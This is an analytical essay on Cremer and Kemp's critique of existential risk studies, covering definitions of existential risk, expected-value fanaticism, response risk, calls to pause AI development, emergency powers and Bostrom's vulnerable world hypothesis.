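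Ord could say that existential security requires only that we keep our options open. Cremer and Kemp answer that an option is worth preserving only if it is good, and that nobody wants to keep the option of a permanent dystopia. So people have to decide what counts as dystopian before the Long Reflection starts. Some good futures also exclude others. If governments permanently banned human genetic enhancement, a transhumanist would see the ban as a loss of potential, while someone who values a humanity without biological castes might see a permissive world as the loss. A temporary pause would keep both futures possible for a while, so Ord's plan looks more workable for reversible measures than for irreversible ones. But people who expect to benefit from a technology soon would lose out from the delay, and whether they should is also a question of values.

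Cremer and Kemp suspect that Ord's supposedly neutral definition already contains answers to some of these questions. The last chapter of *The Precipice* dwells on expansion into space and the transformation of humanity. Ord also counts an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, meaning a permanent return to life without agriculture, as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp ask why, since a person who values freedom, virtue or equality might see nothing abhorrent in a long future without industry. This objection is right about the aftermath but not about the collapse itself, because wild food could feed only a small fraction of eight billion people. Almost everyone would die, which is a catastrophe whatever one thinks about humanity's potential.

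The 2021 paper prefers Bostrom's older definition in one respect, because that definition makes its values explicit by naming technological maturity as the goal. Readers who reject the goal can then reject the definition. When a definition refers only to "potential" or "value", each researcher decides what those words mean, perhaps without noticing.

Unspecified terms like these also make it hard for two people to agree on what counts as an existential risk. Cremer and Kemp ask how much potential an event must destroy, how likely it must be that the loss is permanent, and how probable the event must be before it qualifies. Greaves later answered the first question with a formula in which researchers choose a fraction α, but the formula does not specify how to measure the value that α is a fraction of.

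### Four subjects in place of one

To keep moral questions from deciding scientific ones unnoticed, Cremer and Kemp propose to divide existential risk studies into four subjects:

- Extinction ethics studies how good or bad human extinction would be on different ethical views.
- Existential ethics studies the value of different forms of society, now and in the distant future. Its results would help to define humanity's potential and so to say what an existential risk is.
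- The study of catastrophic risks examines what makes global catastrophes more or less likely.
- The study of extinction risks examines what makes human extinction more or less likely, including the contribution of global catastrophes.

A specialist in catastrophic risks would estimate how likely a nuclear war is and how many people the blasts and the following famine would kill. A specialist in extinction risks would ask whether the survivors might die out. Neither has to know whether a world of small farming villages, centuries later, would be a disappointment. That question belongs to existential ethics, and people who disagree about it can still use the same estimates of famine deaths.

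The division would also prevent a common misunderstanding. Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. Journalists have repeatedly reported this as the chance that humanity will die out, but his figure also covers collapses and dystopias that people would survive.

Cremer and Kemp also want risk research to be about *Homo sapiens*, not the possible successors that Bostrom's definitions include. Researchers can study an existing species empirically and ask its members what they want, which they cannot do with posthumans.

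They do not believe that the division will make risk analysis free of values, because someone still has to choose what to measure, and "10% of humanity" is one such choice. They also expect the subjects to overlap when policymakers ask whether a protective measure is proportionate to the danger.

The scheme has no clear place for entrenched authoritarian rule, although Cremer and Kemp worry a great deal about it. The chance that a worldwide dictatorship comes to power and lasts for ten thousand years is an empirical question, so it does not belong to ethics. Such a dictatorship is not extinction, and it might kill too few people to count as a catastrophe on definitions that refer to deaths. Cremer and Kemp come closest to filling this gap in a footnote, where they suggest that researchers begin by listing dystopias that most ethical theories would reject. Political scientists could then study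 how likely each one is without first agreeing on what an ideal future looks like.

### Whether climate change is an existential risk

Whether a risk counts as existential or merely catastrophic affects how much priority it gets. Bostrom's 2013 paper contrasts efficient philanthropy with "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy", and Cremer and Kemp think that on his view that phrase would plausibly apply to much work on catastrophes from which humanity recovers. Ord is more moderate, but he still gives priority to direct risks, which could themselves cause an existential catastrophe, over "risk factors", which make one more likely.

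Cremer and Kemp deny that anyone understands society and the Earth system well enough to draw the line. Economists struggle to predict national income a year ahead, and whether a single catastrophe can change humanity's long-term course is an unsolved problem of history. But Cremer and Kemp think researchers can identify some long-run patterns. Their example comes from the historian Walter Scheidel, who argues that wealth inequality within countries grows until a state collapse, pandemic, revolution or mass-mobilisation war reduces it.

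Cremer and Kemp's main case is climate change, which some writers in the field had declared not to be an existential risk. They complain that one of these writers, John Halstead, a researcher in the effective altruism movement, did not define the term. Their more important objection is that listing the effects of warming and asking whether together they would kill everyone leaves out how the effects interact with one another, with weak institutions and with governments' responses. They would ask instead how much a given process raises the overall likelihood of extinction in a given state of the world, and by what plausible routes.

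This is a better question, but answering it still requires an estimate. Researchers could compare the estimates for climate change and engineered pandemics, and one may turn out to be a hundred times larger than the other. Halstead could then restate his conclusion as a claim that warming adds little to the likelihood of extinction, but he could no longer justify ending the inquiry by calling warming "not existential".

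Cremer and Kemp add that the distinction between direct and indirect risks favours speculation. Researchers can tell a complete story of how a future AI system kills everyone because few facts constrain it, whereas climate scientists have to fit their stories to a great deal of data. A field that searches for the one hazard that could kill everybody will, they say, "end up writing science fiction". Ord himself says the case for existential risk from AI is more speculative than the case for any other major risk in his book. Cremer and Kemp asked for a more evidence-based way of setting priorities that other researchers could replicate.

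The amount of evidence about a danger is a poor guide to its size. In 1935 nobody had any data on nuclear weapons. A rule that favours well-documented hazards will tend to neglect new ones until they have done some damage, which may be too late if the damage is extinction. Cremer and Kemp accept that assessing unseen risks will always involve speculation, but they want frameworks that need as little of it as possible. Those frameworks would still have to leave room for unprecedented risks.

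### Tiny probabilities of enormous futures

Longtermists often use expected value to compare speculative dangers with familiar ones. Cremer and Kemp single out Bostrom's most extreme example. If there is a 1% chance that 10<sup>54</sup> people will exist in the future, then cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would do as much good as saving a billion people, a hundred billion times over.

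Their reference number points to Bostrom's 2002 paper, but the sentence comes from the 2013 one, where the unit is also different. The 10<sup>54</sup> there is a number of years lived by simulated minds. At a hundred years per life, it comes to 10<sup>52</sup> lives, the figure that Bostrom gives alongside it. A billionth is 10<sup>-9</sup> and a percentage point is 10<sup>-2</sup>, so the cut in risk is 10<sup>-20</sup>. The calculation is therefore:

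10<sup>52</sup> lives × 10<sup>-2</sup> × 10<sup>-20</sup> = 10<sup>30</sup> lives

A hundred billion times a billion is only 10<sup>20</sup>. Bostrom's premises give 10<sup>30</sup>, which is ten billion times larger, so his sentence is either a slip or a very loose lower bound. His conclusion still holds, since 10<sup>30</sup> lives are worth more than 10<sup>20</sup>. But with numbers this large, one of the field's best-known calculations can be off by ten orders of magnitude without changing anyone's priorities.

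The 1% looks like a cautious allowance for error. It matters little beside the choice of future. Newberry, in *How many lives does the future hold*, reports that Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives at least 10<sup>35</sup> human lives, or at least 10<sup>58</sup> if one allows for digital people. The value of the same cut in risk then varies as follows, leaving out the 1%:

| Assumed future | Number of lives | Lives saved in expectation by a cut of 10<sup>-20</sup> |
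|---|---|---|
| Humanity stays on Earth | 10<sup>16</sup> | 10<sup>-4</sup> |
| Human lives within known physical limits | 10<sup>35</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Simulated minds, estimate of 2013 | 10<sup>52</sup> | 10<sup>32</sup> |
| Digital people, estimate of 2014 | 10<sup>58</sup> | 10<sup>38</sup> |

If humanity stays on Earth, the project saves one ten-thousandth of a life. It becomes the most important thing in the world only if future people settle space, and the largest figures also assume that simulated minds count as people. This is the paper's clearest example of value judgments affecting what looks like arithmetic.

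A more general problem arises even for someone who accepts all the values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named it in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*, where he said that he had no satisfactory solution and invited philosophers to find one. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned it into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back double its contents the next day. Pascal refuses, and he refuses larger offers too because he finds them less credible. The mugger then claims to have magical powers to grant any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that this is true, and that the mugger will keep his word, at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10<sup>-16</sup>. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, or 10<sup>18</sup>, so the expected value of the offer is 10<sup>18</sup> × 10<sup>-16</sup> = 100 days.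 The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, who maximises expected value, so he hands it over for an expected profit of 99 days.

Pascal's mistake, if he makes one, is to assign the same probability to a promise of any size. If he had let the probability fall as fast as the promise grew, no offer would have tempted him. This solution is less convincing for existential risk, because estimates of the size of the future come from physics rather than a stranger's word. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* moves the scene to a pub, where a stranger tells a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. The new mugger relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and a realistic, extremely small chance that an everyday action affects it, rather than on magic. Suppose that buying the pint has one chance in 10<sup>40</sup> of saving humanity, and that 10<sup>50</sup> lives are at stake in expectation.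 Buying the pint then saves 10<sup>10</sup> lives in expectation, which is more than the number of people alive today.

Philosophers call the willingness to follow such reasoning "fanaticism", the view that even a tiny chance of a large enough good or harm outweighs any ordinary certainty. There is a good argument for this view, although it sounds easy to reject. Most people would give up the certain rescue of one person for a 99% chance of rescuing a million. Suppose you would always make a similar trade, whatever the odds, and lose a hundredth of your current chance of success in return for a vastly larger rescue. After about 4,600 such trades your chance is below 10<sup>-20</sup>, although every trade looked sensible. To avoid fanaticism you must say which trade was wrong, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Cremer and Kemp accept that there are good reasons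 to defend fanaticism, and they know of no practical and consistent answer to either problem. Until there is one, they want researchers to draw a pragmatic line, such as a minimum probability or a test of plausibility, between mere speculation and the risks that deserve much attention.

Halstead replied, correctly, that longtermists had raised these problems themselves. Bostrom wrote the mugging dialogue, and in *Infinite Ethics* (2011) he also warned that theories which add up value across people are "threatened with paralysis" if the universe is infinite, since nobody can increase or reduce an infinite total. Cremer and Kemp cite some of this literature and call the subject an active area of research. The remaining disagreement is whether anyone should set priorities by expected value while the problems are unsolved. Bostrom published the 10<sup>-20</sup> calculation four years after the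 dialogue.

Halstead also replied that a policy of ignoring tiny probabilities would rule out voting too. Suppose a voter has a one in ten million chance of deciding a national election, and the better government would be worth £50 to each of 60 million people. The expected benefit of the vote is £300, a good return on half an hour, but someone who ignored every chance below one in a million would not vote.

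This reply mostly does not apply to Cremer and Kemp's proposal, because they want to screen out improbable hazards. An election is not an improbable event, even though one voter has very little influence on it. But their test does not exclude Bostrom's calculation, because he thinks that existential risk as a whole is substantial, and the 10<sup>-20</sup> is the amount by which one project would reduce it. A rule excluding reductions below some minimum size would be hard to defend. If ten million donors together cut the risk by one in a million, each of them reduces it by 10<sup>-13</sup>, and it would be absurd to tell them all not to donate.

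The better objection to the 10<sup>-20</sup> figure is that nobody could know it. A project with so small a benefit might just as easily raise the risk by the same amount, which would make its expected value zero. The voter is in a much better position, because political scientists can estimate the chance of a tie from past elections and she knows which candidate her ballot helps.

Cremer and Kemp report that scholars in the field usually avoid the question of what to do about improbable dangers by saying that the main dangers are not improbable, and that advanced AI in particular is likely enough this century to justify action. This is a reasonable defence of work on AI if the probability estimate is sound but, as Cremer and Kemp say, it doesn't answer the question for dangers that really are improbable.

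### Where rival values agree

A commenter had told Cremer in 2020 that almost every ethical theory favours reducing existential risk, and defenders of the field responded to *Democratising Risk* with a similar argument. If people with different values support the same policy, the founders' unusual values matter much less.

One can test this without transhumanist assumptions. Suppose that eight billion people are alive at any time and each lives for 80 years. Over 100,000 years, which is less time than *Homo sapiens* has already existed, that makes 1,250 successive populations, or 10<sup>13</sup> lives. Someone who counts each future person as only 1% of a living person would still give the future as much weight as 10<sup>11</sup> present lives, about 12 times the present population.

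For this person, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a billion present lives. Someone who gives future people no weight still has a strong reason to act, because a one-point cut in the risk of a disaster that kills everyone now alive saves 80 million of them in expectation. Cremer and Kemp also mention reasons that do not depend on counting people. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, for instance, holds that extinction is wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because billions of people would never be born. So these views do converge, and Cremer and Kemp accept this as far as extinction goes.

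It does not extend to minute reductions in risk. With the future worth 10<sup>11</sup> lives, Bostrom's cut of 10<sup>-20</sup> saves a billionth of a life in expectation. A project would have to cut the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point to match a programme that saves a million people for certain. Some projects may well achieve that, but their advocates would have to show it with evidence about the project, because the size of the future would no longer be enough to justify it. A person with these modest values would fund asteroid detection, pandemic preparedness and malaria nets, and would compare them case by case.

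The convergence does not extend to permanent stagnation. The 10<sup>13</sup> people in the calculation live on Earth, in ordinary bodies, without any technological breakthrough, so the future whose loss makes extinction so terrible is itself an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. Cremer and Kemp therefore ask the field to say openly which risks threaten humanity on a broad range of values, and which count as risks only on a particular idea of what humanity could become.

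## The 2021 paper: when protection becomes a danger

A government that tries to prevent one catastrophe can cause another. Cremer and Kemp consider this the worst harm existential risk studies could do, worse than wasting money on mistaken speculation. They think the techno-utopian approach is especially prone to it, because its proponents tend to treat the arrival of dangerous technology as inevitable and want to protect a future they consider so valuable that almost any measure might seem justified.

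### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response

Most of the field's best-known books go through the dangers hazard by hazard. Climate scientists and disaster specialists divide a risk into more parts. Cremer and Kemp favour a version with four:

- The hazard is the event or process that could do harm, such as an earthquake.
- Exposure is whoever and whatever stands in its way, such as a city on the fault line.
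- Vulnerability is how easily they come to harm, for example because the buildings are weak.
- Response is what people do about the danger. A government that censors news of the earthquake may hide where survivors are trapped.

Response risk is the harm that may come from measures taken against a risk, and leaving it out of an assessment can reverse the recommendation. Suppose a country faces a 5% chance of a disaster, and a protective measure would cut this to 2% but bring its own 4% chance of an equally bad disaster. The total risk would rise to about 6%, so the country would be safer doing nothing. An analyst who considered only the original hazard would see a three-point reduction in risk and recommend the measure.

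Cremer and Kemp illustrate this with a plan to cool the Earth by spraying sunlight-reflecting particles, or aerosols, into the upper atmosphere. Kemp had examined the plan with Aaron Tang in another 2021 paper. The danger comes from depending on the aerosols, which do not look like a global catastrophic threat in themselves. They fall out of the atmosphere within a year or two, so aircraft have to keep replacing them, while much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries. Suppose aerosols hold warming at 1.5°C when greenhouse gases would otherwise cause 3°C. If the flights stopped for good, most of the suppressed 1.5°C would return within a decade or two, several times faster than the planet is warming now. Climate researchers call this "termination shock".

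A short interruption to the spraying would do little damage, because the particles linger and other countries could send up spare aircraft. A severe shock would require a long outage and a lot of masked warming. Cremer and Kemp imagine a volcanic eruption, a solar flare or a nuclear war destroying the system, so that survivors of one disaster face another. Their scenario is a good example of a danger that a list of hazards would miss. It does not show that spraying would be a mistake, since unmasked warming also does harm. The comparison depends on how much warming the aerosols mask and for how long.

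The same approach makes some smaller hazards look more serious. Ord concentrates on supervolcanoes, but Cremer and Kemp point out that a lesser eruption could be catastrophic if it broke infrastructure that many countries depend on. They concede that analysing all four parts is harder but say, without demonstrating it, that the result will be more accurate. Each added part needs its own estimates, and Beard and colleagues had found that researchers struggled to produce good ones for the hazards alone.

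### Whether anyone can stop a technology

Cremer and Kemp suggest that researchers in the field focus on hazards because they believe in technological determinism, the view that technology advances along its own path whatever people choose. If a dangerous invention is bound to arrive, there is little point in asking who profits from it or how to keep people out of its way, and one can only hope that a protective invention arrives first.

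Cremer and Kemp find several versions of this belief. Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture" holds that humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability if development does not cease. The political scientist Allan Dafoe argues that military and economic competition selects for technologies that give a strong strategic advantage, so somebody will almost certainly build them. Many effective altruists think that controlling technology is possible in principle but too difficult to be a good use of money. These claims differ, and Bostrom's allows for the possibility that development stops. Cremer and Kemp argue that the claims nonetheless have the same practical effect, because people who hold them tend to set aside bans and moratoriums (temporary halts).

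This matters because researchers in the field attribute most of the danger to technology. Ord's best guess for the risk of extinction from natural causes is between 0 and 0.05% per century. He puts the risk of existential catastrophe from all causes at one in six, more than 300 times the top of that range. Cremer and Kemp ask why researchers who believe these numbers so rarely consider how to stop the dangerous developments. Ord considers AI the largest contributor to the risk, but in *The Precipice* he recommends supporting research into making advanced AI safe and does not recommend a moratorium on building it.

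They also notice that the field is more willing to propose stopping some work in biology, such as experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Biology may be easier to control, but they have not seen a convincing argument that it is. They suspect the real reason is that the field wants a techno-utopian future, which needs advanced AI but not enhanced viruses. A simpler explanation is that relatively few laboratories do these virus experiments, often with public grants that a government can withdraw, whereas AI has many commercial users and large companies behind it. That would make it harder to halt AI, but not less desirable to do so.

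Their main counterexample to determinism is weather modification. The United States tried to extend the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supply lines. In 1976 governments agreed the ENMOD convention against hostile use of such techniques, and Cremer and Kemp say that it seems to have curtailed further research. The example is weaker than they suggest. The convention expressly allows peaceful uses, and several countries still seed clouds to make rain. Dafoe's argument is also about technologies that give a strong advantage. Heavier rain over a supply route gave only a modest and unreliable one, so the armed forces lost little by giving it up.

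Lalitha Sundaram, a researcher at CSER, gives a better example in *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (2023). In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford University and his colleagues publicly asked scientists to postpone certain experiments, although nobody had yet been harmed. As far as anyone can tell, scientists complied. In 1975 they met at Asilomar in California and agreed to match the strictness of laboratory containment to each experiment's estimated risk, and to keep deferring the most dangerous experiments.

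These scientists gave up work they wanted to do while it was new and promising, which is hard to reconcile with determinism. But they were few, they knew one another and the pause was short. Sundaram adds that the meeting consisted mostly of about 150 molecular biologists, with one bioethicist, and that the agenda left out biological warfare and gene therapy. So Asilomar is evidence that a profession can pause, but weaker evidence that competing states or companies can.

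### Speeding up some technologies and slowing others

The field's usual alternative to a ban is differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that the protective ones arrive first. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody has explained how to tell, years in advance, which inventions will be dangerous. They also argue that it is unclear why governments would find it easier to adjust the speeds of many interconnected technologies across the world than to ban the worst ones.

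On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called Rubi complained that Cremer and Kemp had consulted more than 20 reviewers and still ignored opposing arguments. Cremer answered that arguments for differential development certainly existed. She said their objection was that a central part of the field's policy advice had little peer-reviewed evidence behind it, and that they could not address every counterargument.

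One of the missing arguments is in a journal article they cite, Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which argues that timing matters even if people will eventually develop everything. A vaccine is worth more if it exists before the virus, and a dangerous invention may do less harm if it arrives when governments are better able to handle it. Bostrom admits that the strategy is difficult but thinks some cases are fairly obvious. He says scientists should not work on bioweapons or on cheaper ways to enrich uranium with lasers, and should improve systems for detecting disease outbreaks. He addresses this advice to individual researchers and funders as well as governments. This partly answers the question about feasibility, since a foundation can decline to fund a project on its own, whereas a worldwide ban needs many governments to agree.

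Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues, including Dafoe, defended the strategy more fully in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They argue that governments already do something similar when they support low-emission energy so that it can replace fossil fuels, and they distinguish between technologies that make another technology safer, those that defend against it and those that substitute for it. Cremer and Kemp could only have answered Bostrom's argument, because this paper came out after theirs. Rubi was right that they should have answered it, but Cremer was also right that an argument and a few plausible examples are not much evidence that anyone can carry out the strategy at scale.

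The two sides are also closer than they seem. Banning a technology is the extreme case of slowing it, and Bostrom says it can make sense to give up "particularly perilous directions". Cremer and Kemp write as if he dismissed this. They quote a popular version of his argument, in which he says that stopping is "hardly realistic" and would itself be a catastrophe. In the journal article, he says this about ending nearly all invention everywhere, before turning to the limited restrictions he supports.

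### Stopping AI since 2021

Later evidence from within the field supports Cremer and Kemp's claim that, when they wrote, it had avoided the question of stopping AI. Katja Grace works on AI risk and was the lead author of the survey of AI researchers on which Ord had relied. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022), she wrote that her impression was that people worried about extinction from AI had historically dismissed or ignored attempts to slow it down.

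That soon changed. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which Cremer and Kemp had listed among the field's organisations, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the strongest model available. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued for an international halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

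The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" (July 2026) and the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" (September 2026), by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, are about the speed of AI development. Slowing the race while companies keep building is closer to differential development than to the bans Cremer and Kemp had in mind, but it still departs from the idea that nobody can influence the pace at all.

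These calls don't refute a claim about what researchers had written by 2021, but they do show that the field has moved, and they count against part of Cremer and Kemp's explanation. Yudkowsky has long been a transhumanist, and he wants a halt. This is compatible with his values because a delay is not a permanent stop. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), one of the texts Cremer and Kemp use to describe the techno-utopian approach, Bostrom calculated that on a utilitarian view, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. Someone who accepts that calculation should welcome a 50-year pause if it makes AI even slightly safer.

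This also weakens the "trap" that Cremer and Kemp describe, in which techno-utopians must either build dangerous technologies or suffer the existential catastrophe of never building them. The second danger arises only if people stop for ever. Ord's warning that an end to technological progress would "ensure our destruction at the hands of natural risks" also depends on the timescale. At a natural risk of 0.05% per century, humanity would have less than a 1% chance of lasting a million years, so over that period Ord is right unless existing technology could protect us. A pause of one century would expose humanity to at most that 0.05% risk. Cremer and Kemp also make the reasonable point that people could develop defences against asteroids and supervolcanoes without developing everything else.

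Bans carry response risks as well. A forum commenter doubted that the United States, China and Russia would all give up a technology with large military and economic benefits unless global governance held them to it, and Cremer and Kemp are wary of strong global powers. An AI ban would need inspectors, some control over computing hardware and a way to deal with countries that refused. Cremer and Kemp call the response risk of the techno-utopian approach "especially high", but they cannot establish this without comparing the approach with its alternatives, which they say they will not do.

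### Emergency powers and the "Stomp Reflex"

When politicians describe an issue as a threat to national security, they take it out of ordinary politics. Emergency measures become easier to justify, and decisions pass to unelected military and intelligence officials. Political scientists call this securitisation. Cremer and Kemp fear that human extinction is the ideal subject for it, because governments can excuse more when the threat is larger.

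Cremer and Kemp use the term "Stomp Reflex" for governments' habit of using emergency powers to reassert their authority. Such powers are meant to protect institutions through a crisis and then lapse, but they argue that leaders often keep them, as in the last years of the Roman Republic and of Weimar Germany. They also cite disaster research suggesting that mass panic, which defenders of emergency rule fear, is largely a myth and that panic among elites is the greater danger.

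Their modern example is the Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They link it to PRISM, the surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. PRISM relied on a 2008 law, but the government did use the Patriot Act to collect Americans' phone records in bulk until Congress ended the practice in 2015. The emergency measure lasted 14 years before ordinary politics partly reversed it, which fits a milder version of their argument.

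Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, because they are an existing threat on the scale that the field studies. In the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear attack. Cremer and Kemp follow Elaine Scarry, who calls this system a "thermonuclear monarchy" and argues that it violates the constitution. They also point to the secrecy surrounding the weapons, which reduced democratic control and was of doubtful use in preventing other countries from getting the bomb. Presidential control began partly as a restraint on the armed forces. After the bombing of Nagasaki, Harry Truman ordered that nobody drop another atomic bomb without his express authority. The threat of a sudden attack then became the main reason to leave the decision with one person, and the arrangement has outlasted the Cold War by more than 30 years. Presidential control is their strongest example of a lasting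 concentration of power, although it comes from one country and one technology.

### What the disaster study measured

Cremer and Kemp also claim that emergency powers make crises worse. They cite a 2018 working paper by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, and report that deaths rose with the number of emergency provisions the executive used. Bjørnskov and Voigt published their analysis of the question in the journal *Public Choice* as *Emergencies* (2022).

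They examined natural disasters in up to 122 countries from 1990 to 2011, counting only those that affected at least one person in a thousand. This gave them up to 1,511 observations, each covering one country in one year. They then scored each constitution from 0 to 1 on six points. Three measure how easily a government can declare an emergency, based on who may declare it, who must consent and on what grounds. The other three measure the powers it gains by doing so, based on whether it can dissolve parliament, suspend basic rights, and seize property or censor the media.

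The statistical model predicts the number of deaths from these scores and from the number of people affected, which stands in for the size of the disaster. It also takes account of income, population, type of government, region and the previous year's deaths, among other things. The equation is roughly

ln(killed) = α + β ln(affected) + γ (emergency powers) + other factors + error

where "ln" is the natural logarithm. If emergency powers saved lives, γ would be negative. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that it was positive for the powers a government gains, so more people died where the constitution offered the executive more. The power to suspend basic rights accounted for most of the effect. How easily a government could declare an emergency made no significant difference overall, but it did in earthquakes and floods when they allowed the effect to vary with the size of the disaster. They write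 that 15% of the people affected die in such disasters where declaring an emergency is particularly easy. This is hard to take literally. If the figure is a coefficient on the logarithm of the number affected, it means that a 1% increase in that number goes with a 0.15% increase in deaths.

The study does not quite support Cremer and Kemp's description of it. Bjørnskov and Voigt scored the powers that constitutions allow, not the ones that governments used. Governments had declared an emergency in only 23% of the observations, and the link between constitutional powers and deaths was not significantly different in those cases, although the estimates were imprecise. Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most plausible explanation for the link is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power, but this would be more convincing if the extra deaths had appeared mainly where governments declared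 emergencies. Countries with generous emergency clauses may also differ in some way that the controls do not capture, although Bjørnskov and Voigt found no sign that countries with more disasters wrote more generous clauses.

The finding is still a problem for anyone who defends emergency powers on the grounds that they save lives, because there is no evidence that they reduced deaths. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *The Effectiveness of Emergency Constitutions after Natural Disasters*, report the same pattern. The evidence on repression is more mixed. Davenport found in 1996 that governments repressed less where the constitution provided for emergencies, while Keith and Poe found in 2004 that tighter limits on the executive were associated with more human rights abuse.

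Later, in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali examined 853 declarations of emergency and classed 115 of them (13%) as unlawful. Governments were more likely to break the law after political turmoil than after natural disasters, and autocracies did so more often than democracies. In *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found that during the pandemic, unlawful emergencies were instead substantially more likely among democracies, and that a stronger rule of law and more permissive emergency clauses both increased the risk.

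This finding is the most relevant to Cremer and Kemp's argument because Covid was a worldwide threat and governments everywhere had to respond quickly. It suggests that good institutions in normal times do not guarantee lawful behaviour in a global emergency. But an unlawful emergency is not the same as a dictatorship, and most declarations in the larger dataset were lawful. The evidence supports a warning that leaders may abuse a catastrophe, though it cannot show how often a warning about human extinction would lead to authoritarian rule.

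Many movements, including environmental ones, could set off the Stomp Reflex. Cremer and Kemp think that techno-utopian arguments are especially open to misuse, because the expected value of a vast future can outweigh any present harm. They compare this with Stalin's use of Marx, who never intended communism to justify a brutal dictatorship. They also quote Bostrom's view in 2002 that a country's decision to develop an extinction-threatening technology outside international control could count as "an act of aggression" and justify a pre-emptive strike. The Bostrom passage is better evidence for their claim than their complaint about the word "security" in Ord's "existential security".

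### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The dispute over misuse is mainly about Bostrom's 2019 article. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back. In his main example, anyone could have made an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Physicists could not have kept the secret for long, governments could not have confiscated all the glass and metal, and a few people would have used the bomb whatever the punishment.

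Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is the claim that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual from committing a serious crime, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people have many different motives, with a few wanting mass destruction. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The hypothesis therefore covers global catastrophes from which humanity might recover.

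Bostrom argues that ending all invention is unrealistic and that, if protection is much harder than destruction, slowing dangerous inventions only buys time. He thinks changing people's motives would help little. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people in a population of eight billion, would cause mass destruction and could not be deterred. Halving their number might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because in many scenarios those remaining would still be enough to cause a catastrophe. For weapons that individuals can make, that leaves policing effective enough to catch the makers in time, and for dangers that come from states, strong global governance.

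He then describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI programs monitor the recordings, and human "freedom officers" review suspicious cases and can send the police or a drone. He suggests the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. He also predicts that if small groups had already destroyed several cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

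Cremer and Kemp write that Bostrom "argues for the need" for extreme surveillance, and that aspiring autocrats could easily use such ideas. Forum commenters called this uncharitable, and the text of Bostrom's article largely supports them. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. He treats it as one reason for surveillance and global governance, which is stronger the more probable the hypothesis is, and he declines to judge whether it outweighs the reasons against. He also warns that despots could protect themselves from rebellion, an intolerant majority could leave dissenters nowhere to hide, and a captured world government might end political progress for ever. Sundaram criticises Bostrom's reliance on control from above but says that Bostrom does not call such a system desirable.

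In their reply on the forum, Cremer and Kemp said that what matters is how readers perceive the work and who those readers are. They pointed out that Bostrom published it in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications at the top. He ended a popular version in the magazine *Aeon* by telling people with influence that fundamental changes in policing or global governance "might be the only way to stabilise our civilisation". According to Cremer and Kemp, he made "turnkey totalitarianism" the centrepiece of his TED talk and his interview with the podcaster Sam Harris, rather than presenting it as one hypothetical solution among others.

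Their general principle is too demanding, because almost any idea about danger can be misread by somebody. Their points about presentation are stronger, since Bostrom chose the journal and agreed to the interviews. The box is more careful than Cremer and Kemp suggest. It says that worldwide surveillance would be needed for a "general capacity" to deal with black balls, and then recommends narrower measures, such as background checks in some laboratories and close monitoring of a few suppliers of synthetic DNA. But a policymaker who read only the box would not learn that Bostrom regards the hypothesis as unproven, or that surveillance could protect a tyrant.

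The defence that the argument is conditional has another weakness, which neither side of the forum exchange emphasised. Bostrom thinks it risky to wait to build a surveillance system until a particular danger is in view, because the work would take many years and the warning might come too late. Anyone persuaded by this would have reason to start building the system while the hypothesis was still uncertain, and the harms of surveillance would begin then, whether or not a black ball existed.

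Bostrom also sets few conditions on how the new powers should come about. For the purposes of his hypothesis, he says, it would be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a solution on everybody else in an emergency, and the solution need not rely "only on fully legitimate means". He recognises that legitimacy may matter for other reasons. Cremer and Kemp could have built a stronger criticism on this passage than on the surveillance tags, because here he treats the consent of the people under control as a separate question from their safety.

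Consent may affect safety too. Cremer and Kemp argue that mass surveillance has little record of preventing terrorist attacks in the United States, and that the people who run it often belong to the same states and companies that create the worst hazards. The first point is weak against Bostrom's scenario, since his system would watch everyone far more closely than any existing programme. The second is stronger, and Bostrom partly agrees with it, noting that the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments with great control over their own people, and that better surveillance at home could make such wars worse. The same system could therefore reduce the danger from individuals and increase the danger from states. Bostrom writes that he will say "almost nothing" about the potential downsides, because they are already well known. This omits most of the response risk, which has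 to be considered to judge whether the Panopticon would make the world safer.

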